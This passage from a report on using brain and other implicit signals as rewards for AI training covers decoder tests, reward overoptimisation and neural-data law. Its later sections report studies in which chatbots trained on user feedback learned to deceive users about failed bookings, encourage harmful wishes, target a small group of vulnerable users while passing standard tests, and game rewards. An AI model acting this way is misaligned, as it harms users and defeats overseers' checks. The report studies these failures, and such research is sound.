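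Poole and Lee similarly note that a person has to gather enough evidence of an error before any kind of feedback is possible, including a brain response. They also describe two ways around this limit. Researchers have looked for error responses to mistakes that people foresee, such as a collision that is about to happen. Slower states, such as frustration or stress, might also show how someone feels about a whole sequence of actions.

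Both would extend the signal in time, but neither can include a consequence that the person hasn't thought of. A developer could show people the outcome first and record their reaction, as the hindsight method does with judgements. This would require an accurate simulation of the outcome, and once people had seen it, they could just say what they think.

### Wanting and liking

Even a clearly positive signal can fail to distinguish wanting from liking. Neuroscientists use "wanting" for the motivation to get something and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food, but they still make the facial movements that go with pleasure when they taste something sweet. People with an addiction may show the opposite pattern, craving a drug they no longer enjoy much.

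Someone trying to give up online gambling may feel a strong pull towards a betting site, get little pleasure from it and intend to stay away. An assistant trained on signs of wanting would open the site. One trained on signs of liking might suggest a film instead, which is better, though the person didn't ask for one. To serve the person's intent, the assistant should help them block the site, even if the block annoys them when they try to visit it.

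Where people look and click may be closer to wanting, and a smile may be closer to liking, but neither connection is reliable. Measuring both could reveal a conflict between wanting and liking, but a developer would still have to ask which one the person endorses. Revealed preference has much the same problem, except that a brain signal may reflect an impulse before the person has decided whether to act on it.

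### Adding a signal to a judgement

Supporters of implicit signals can accept most of these objections, because a signal is useful if it adds something to people's judgements, even if it can't replace them.

Suppose labellers approve 100 answers, 20 of which don't serve the user's intent. The labellers show some sign of doubt, such as an error response or a long hesitation, while reading 10 of the 20 bad answers and 16 of the 80 good ones. If the developer sends those 26 answers for a second review, the reviewers will find half of the bad answers by checking about a quarter of all the answers. The signal is weak, since 16 of the 26 warnings are false, but it is still valuable. If the sign of doubt instead appeared for 30% of both good and bad answers, it would not help the developer choose which answers to review.

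A decoder that reproduces the labeller's verdict with 100% accuracy adds no information to it. A useful decoder must be right in some cases where the verdict is wrong, but developers who calibrate it on verdicts count those cases as its mistakes. The accuracy figures in most studies therefore can't show whether a signal would be a useful addition to the verdicts.

One promising use of brain signals is to identify people's own mistakes. Suppose someone showing a robot how to carry a tray knocks over a glass. A robot that copies the demonstration will learn to knock over the glass too. Poole and Lee suggest recording the person's brain activity during the demonstration, so that an error response can mark the knock as a mistake without interrupting them. The involuntary signal could reflect the person's intent more closely than their behaviour does. Poole and Lee knew of no extensive research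 on combining demonstrations with error responses, but they describe a study that used the probability of an error response to weight each robot movement when inferring the user's goal.

They also suggest combining brain signals with gaze, which could show whether a person was reacting to the robot or to something else in view. This would help with reverse inference by ruling out some other causes of the signal, though it couldn't distinguish surprise at the robot from disapproval of it.

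### The debate over brain data for alignment

In 2021, writers on the online forum LessWrong debated whether brain–computer interfaces could help with AI alignment. Supporters argued that someone who answers questions for half an hour while wearing a recording device provides far more data than someone who only types. They hoped that, beyond a yes or no, a recording could show separately how funny, exciting or unpleasant an output seemed, whereas few people could rate it on fifteen such scales at once. They accepted that someone would first have to match the recordings to people's reports, and that a simple scale from 1 to 10 might work as well.

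niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, collected arguments on both sides and concluded that nobody had explained in enough detail how the technology would make AI go well. A person with a keyboard can already do most of what a person with a brain interface could do to supervise an AI system, including giving feedback. The interface may make this faster, but if it makes people twice as effective and the AI system then becomes twice as capable, the advantage disappears. niplav also doubts that the brain stores final goals separately from habits and from the means of reaching those goals, in a form that an AI system could use.

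A deeper objection is that more data helps only if a theory connects it to values. A 64-electrode cap that takes 1,000 readings a second from each electrode produces about 115 million numbers in half an hour. Most of them have nothing to do with what the person wants, and the ones that do are unlabelled.

Even perfect data would not settle what a person intends. Suppose someone eats a biscuit every afternoon. They may want the biscuits, they may want to avoid them and keep failing, or they may have no wish either way and eat from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. A complete map of the person's brain would show how the behaviour comes about, but someone would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as a preference and which as a failure of self-control. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the simplest may be that the person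 has no preferences at all.

More assumptions can narrow the possibilities. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and people tend to regret acting against their preferences. Brain recordings might help test such assumptions, for instance by showing whether a person's response to the biscuit resembles their response to other things they regret.

Human comparisons, like brain data, need a theory that connects them to a person's values. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices depend on values in a particular way, and this assumption is sometimes wrong. Interpreting an EEG recording requires a further theory that connects voltages to judgements, and the evidence for that theory usually comes from people's reports.

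### Tests that could settle the question

Researchers could test much of this with existing equipment. The table lists five tests and the studies that come closest to each.

| Test | Result that would favour the signal | Closest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The same action under opposite goals | The decoder's output reverses when the goal does | *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* |
| A personal wish that differs from the task's best policy | The signal follows the wish | No clear test; Santaniello and colleagues propose labels that would allow one |
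| People left out of the decoder's training | The decoder still does better than guessing | Kim and colleagues: yes. Santaniello and colleagues: no |
| Predictions without brain data | Adding the brain signal improves them | Harada and Oseki compared EEG with text alone; Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a simple hazard measure |
| Judgements after reflection | The signal predicts changes of mind | No clear test |

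The experiment in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* comes closest to showing that a brain signal can track a person's goal. Seven people watched videos of a simulated robot moving left, right or forward. The video of each movement was always the same, but a left turn was correct after an instruction to go left and wrong after an instruction to go right. The decoder therefore couldn't tell correct movements from wrong ones just by recognising the movement. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and wrong movements, was 91%. A decoder that never reported an error would score 50%, however rare errors were.

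Seven people then directed a real robot with gestures they chose themselves, without on-screen instructions. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 90%. The robot learned which action each gesture called for, with the decoded brain signal as its only reward. This is better evidence than most robot experiments provide, because the user's own command determined which action was correct.

Surprise could still explain the signal, because only 11% of the robot's actions in the training sessions were wrong and people had reason to expect correct ones. A stricter test would tell participants that the robot is faulty and usually turns the wrong way. If the decoder still reported errors after wrong turns and not after correct ones, its output would track the goal.

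The commands were also very simple. To test whether a decoder tracks personal wishes, researchers could ask participants beforehand how they would like a robot to hand them a cup. Some might prefer a slow approach from the side, while a robot trained for speed would come straight at them. Participants would then watch both movements equally often. If the decoder favoured the fast movement for everyone, it would be measuring how well the robot performed the task, even if it had predicted the original labels accurately.

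The reflection test is the most direct test of intent. Zhang and colleagues collected some of the data it needs, since their participants judged each image twice. They discarded the trials in which the two judgments differed, but those trials could have shown whether the brain activity matched the first answer or the second. Ten people judged 130 images each, so if they had changed their minds about one image in ten, there would have been about 130 such trials.

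A fuller version would give people new facts between the two judgements. Participants would read an answer while researchers recorded their brain activity, eye movements and response time, and would then say whether they approved. Next they would see evidence about whether the answer was true, take time to consider it and judge again. Researchers would compare the first recordings for approved answers that participants later rejected with those for approved answers they still accepted. If the recordings differ, the signal contains information about intent that the first judgement lacked. If they don't, a developer can't use the signal to detect errors that readers miss.

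## What happens when a system is trained to produce the signal

A signal could pass all these tests and still fail as a reward, because the tests use outputs that nobody chose for their effect on the signal, while training searches for outputs that increase it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How a good correlation breaks

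The correlation can break in four steps:

1. Researchers record people's reactions to ordinary outputs and train a decoder. Among these outputs, the decoded score mostly rises and falls with how well the output serves the person.
2. The score also depends on other things, such as a reassuring tone. They vary little in the recordings, so they do little harm there.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever made the score high.
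4. If the system can raise the score more easily through tone than through better answers, its tone changes most. Its outputs stop resembling the recorded ones, and the old correlation no longer holds.

Suppose a chatbot advises tenants, and a decoder estimates their satisfaction. The score adds the answer's usefulness to the effect of its tone.

| Answer | Usefulness | Effect of tone | Decoded score |
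|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, recorded | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C, recorded | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| D, recorded | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| E, found during training | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The decoder ranks the four recorded answers in the right order, and its scores have a 0.98 correlation with usefulness. But training favours E, which is much less useful than D.

Random noise alone would do less damage. If usefulness and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in usefulness. If the noise has nine times the variance, the share is a tenth, but usefulness still rises with the score. Usefulness falls only if the errors grow faster than the benefits at high scores, as they do with E.

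### Over-optimising a learned reward

Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons have this problem too. Measuring it with people would take many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the newly trained reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

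The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true gain:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

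More data and larger reward models reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The threshold may differ for brain signals, but decoder studies are often this small. Zhang and colleagues' ten participants, for example, judged 1,300 images in total.

RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that point, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that skip the reward model and learn directly from comparisons, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well.

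Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, released in September, worked out how far a developer can usefully optimise with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and K is large, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.3σ and a million limit it to 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests that K should grow roughly with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

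To test this, the team treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each trained model to select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

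This result suggests that the abundance of implicit signals, which their supporters often cite, helps little on its own. The theory also rests on an assumption that favours decoders: that labels depend only on true quality and random noise, with no systematic errors such as mistaking surprise for disapproval. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model on the learned reward.

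### What researchers have tested with decoded signals

None of the brain-signal experiments has produced a curve like Gao and colleagues'. That would require optimising a decoded score increasingly hard while separately measuring whether the person got what they wanted. The closest is the robot-arm study, in which Kim and colleagues varied the weight on the decoded signal and success fell at the highest weight. That drop could be over-optimisation, but the results were noisy and measured task success, not anyone's preference. The arm also learned from old recordings, so its actions couldn't change a person's brain response.

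Zhuang and colleagues' car drove well in a new town, which suggests that it wasn't merely exploiting errors in the network that predicted brain responses. But hand-written rules also shaped its reward, and a system rewarded only on predicted brain responses would be more likely to exploit such errors.

The evidence is better for signals from ordinary use. When Han and colleagues gave more weight to predicted heart reactions from users, Meta's chatbot received more hearts but became less helpful. OpenAI also based part of the reward for its sycophantic GPT-4o update on users' ratings.

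### Three ways to earn a high score

A system can raise a decoded score without serving the person in three ways, which need different remedies.

| What the system exploits | Is the decoder's reading correct? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the decoder | No | A robot arm's sudden movements make people blink, and the decoder mistakes the blinks for approval |
| The person's state | Yes | A chatbot falsely reports that it has booked a flight, and the user is relieved |
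| The person's wants | Yes | A news feed turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, who then enjoys conspiracy theories |

A better decoder would fix only the blinking. It would make the other two cases worse, because the system would learn more accurately which lies bring relief and which stories change people. Researchers could discover the blinking by asking viewers whether they approved of the movement. Asking the traveller wouldn't reveal the false booking, but checking with the airline would. The conspiracy theorist is the hardest case, since they sincerely approve of the feed and there may be no missing fact that would change their mind.

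### Training on simulated users

The best evidence on exploiting people's states comes from language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

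| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
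| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

The team then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Average approval would barely reveal this, because going from pleasing none of these users to pleasing all of them would raise it by only 2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

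Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

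The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice situation is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it does not measure how many there are. It also shows a drawback of taking signals directly from users. A model usually has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. Because it often has a lot of information about its user, it could learn what works on that person. A brain signal would give it more detailed feedback on each attempt.

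Later work hasn't settled how serious the problem is with real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that optimising models for simulated audiences also produced misaligned behaviour, but suggests that real users might do better because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of several replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model sometimes preferred replies that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs and decisions, though less strongly than raw user feedback would suggest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied real people in the US, UK and India, measuring both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and actions changed. Researchers could use the same measures before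 and after training a model on decoded signals.

### Changing what people want

If a system can change what a person wants, the developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. Bob at first rates the exposure at −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100.

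If a system is rewarded according to what Bob wants at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first step, when he doesn't want them, and +100 on each later step, when he does. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will change what he wants. A live brain decoder would supply this kind of reward, because it would score each moment by the person's reaction at that moment.

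The developer could use Bob's original wants throughout. A reward model fitted to old recordings does roughly this, and it would protect Bob if the recordings were made before his conversion. If they were made afterwards, the system would try to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Serving people's original wants can also turn them against those wants. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

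A system that planned only one step ahead wouldn't try to convert Bob, because converting him brings no immediate reward. But it would be encouraged to use clickbait, which attracts attention before people learn to distrust it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose wants count, and each either risked harmful influence or made the system too cautious. The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. A rule against all influence would also exclude useful products that are meant to influence people, such as tutors and therapy chatbots.

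People's wants also change without AI's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people for moral judgements over several sessions and trained a separate model on each person's answers. For one group of participants, the models became less accurate over time in three of the four cases tested. A developer can't tell from changed answers alone whether a system influenced the person, the person reconsidered, or the person answered inconsistently.

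### A signal that people cannot withhold

People can't hold back their brain's error response the way they can decline to press a thumbs-up button when they think a chatbot is flattering them. Supporters of brain signals value this because it makes the signal hard to fake, but it also removes one way to resist. Someone wearing an EEG cap can take it off, but while it's on they can't choose to share their reaction to a robot and withhold their reaction to a private message.

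The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) states that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information". It adds that people who consent to a narrow use are unlikely to know how much they are sharing or what others will later be able to decode from it. This matters for AI training because developers may keep recordings for years. A person might agree to let a company decode whether they liked a picture, and a later decoder might infer their mood or health from the same recording.

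### Neural-data law and standards

The Colorado law defines neural data as information that is generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help to process. It adds neural data to the "sensitive data" covered by the state's privacy act, but only as part of a broader category, biological data, which it defines as data used or intended for identifying people. The law therefore may not cover EEG data that a company uses only to train a reward model.

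California's law also treats neural data as sensitive but excludes data inferred from non-neural sources. According to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), the law lets people limit a company's use of their neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service they requested. Training a general AI model on a user's brain responses might exceed that limit. Montana and Connecticut passed laws covering neural data in 2025, and Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) reports that Vermont became the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive, with rules on consent, permitted purposes and assessments. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026) records that the governor signed House Bill 380 on 2 September 2026. The bill adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data from 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Delaware joins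 the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026).

The US has no comprehensive federal law on neural data. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* notes that the federal health privacy law doesn't cover most consumer devices, because companies collect the data outside healthcare. A proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, would override state privacy laws such as Delaware's, according to the privacy group EPIC.

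In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It isn't legally binding, but it covers more of the signals used in AI research than the US state definitions of neural data do. According to a January 2026 guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, the Recommendation also applies to eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when they can be used to infer mental states. Software that uses a webcam to estimate preferences from gaze could therefore fall under the Recommendation but outside California's definition.

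The guide's section on work, which is relevant to paid labellers, says that neurotechnology at work should be strictly voluntary, that workers should be able to withdraw at any time, and that employers shouldn't use the data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. A labeller who would lose shifts by refusing to wear an EEG headset hardly has a free choice. For consumer products, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the Recommendation asks countries to ban the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and to restrict its use for "nudging". A developer could break such a rule without meaning to, since no chatbot in the simulated-user experiments was told to manipulate anyone.

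### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to optimise less. Developers can limit how far a model drifts from its starting point, allow less drift when they have little data, and stop training when an independent measure begins to fall. This works best against decoder errors and is less reliable against manipulation, which Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned within a few rounds. The safeguard also requires an independent measure, such as considered judgements from people whose signals the developer didn't use in training.

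Training a system on a fixed set of recordings prevents it from experimenting on people while it learns. It also lets participants know what a company has collected before they agree to its use. But the system can still exploit errors in a reward model fitted to the recordings, and it can influence people after release. As people change, the recordings become a worse guide to what they want, so a developer would need to collect new ones from people the system hasn't influenced.

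Combining signals helps if they have different weaknesses. Flattery may produce a smile, a heart and a pleased brain response together, so combining those three offers little protection against it. How developers combine signals also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward added points for good behaviour to points for correct answers. By step 1,302 of training, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The proposed fix is a gate that awards the behavioural points only when the answer is correct.

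Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and decoded pleasure earns up to 2. If the developer adds the two scores, a wrong answer that delights the user scores 2, while a dull correct one that earns 0.5 for pleasure scores 1.5. If pleasure counts only when the answer is correct, the wrong answer scores 0. This rule would stop a chatbot from earning points by lying about a flight booking, if the developer checks with the airline. The rule is much harder to apply to career advice, because no program can check the answer.

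Explicit confirmation gives people back the chance to refuse. A robot that detects unease as its arm comes close could ask, "Should I keep further away?" and change its behaviour only if the person agrees. This takes a few seconds, but it catches many decoder errors and lets the person reject an inference they don't endorse. Confirmation works less well when the system has misled the person, because a traveller who believes the false booking is real will confirm that all is well. The developer should therefore ask again once the outcome is known, and check results for individual users as well as averages, since a system may be harming only 2% of them.

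Confirmation is weakest when the person's wants have changed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She might confirm both requests sincerely. The assistant could remind her of the earlier one and ask what changed, but a developer would still have to decide how much authority to give each request.
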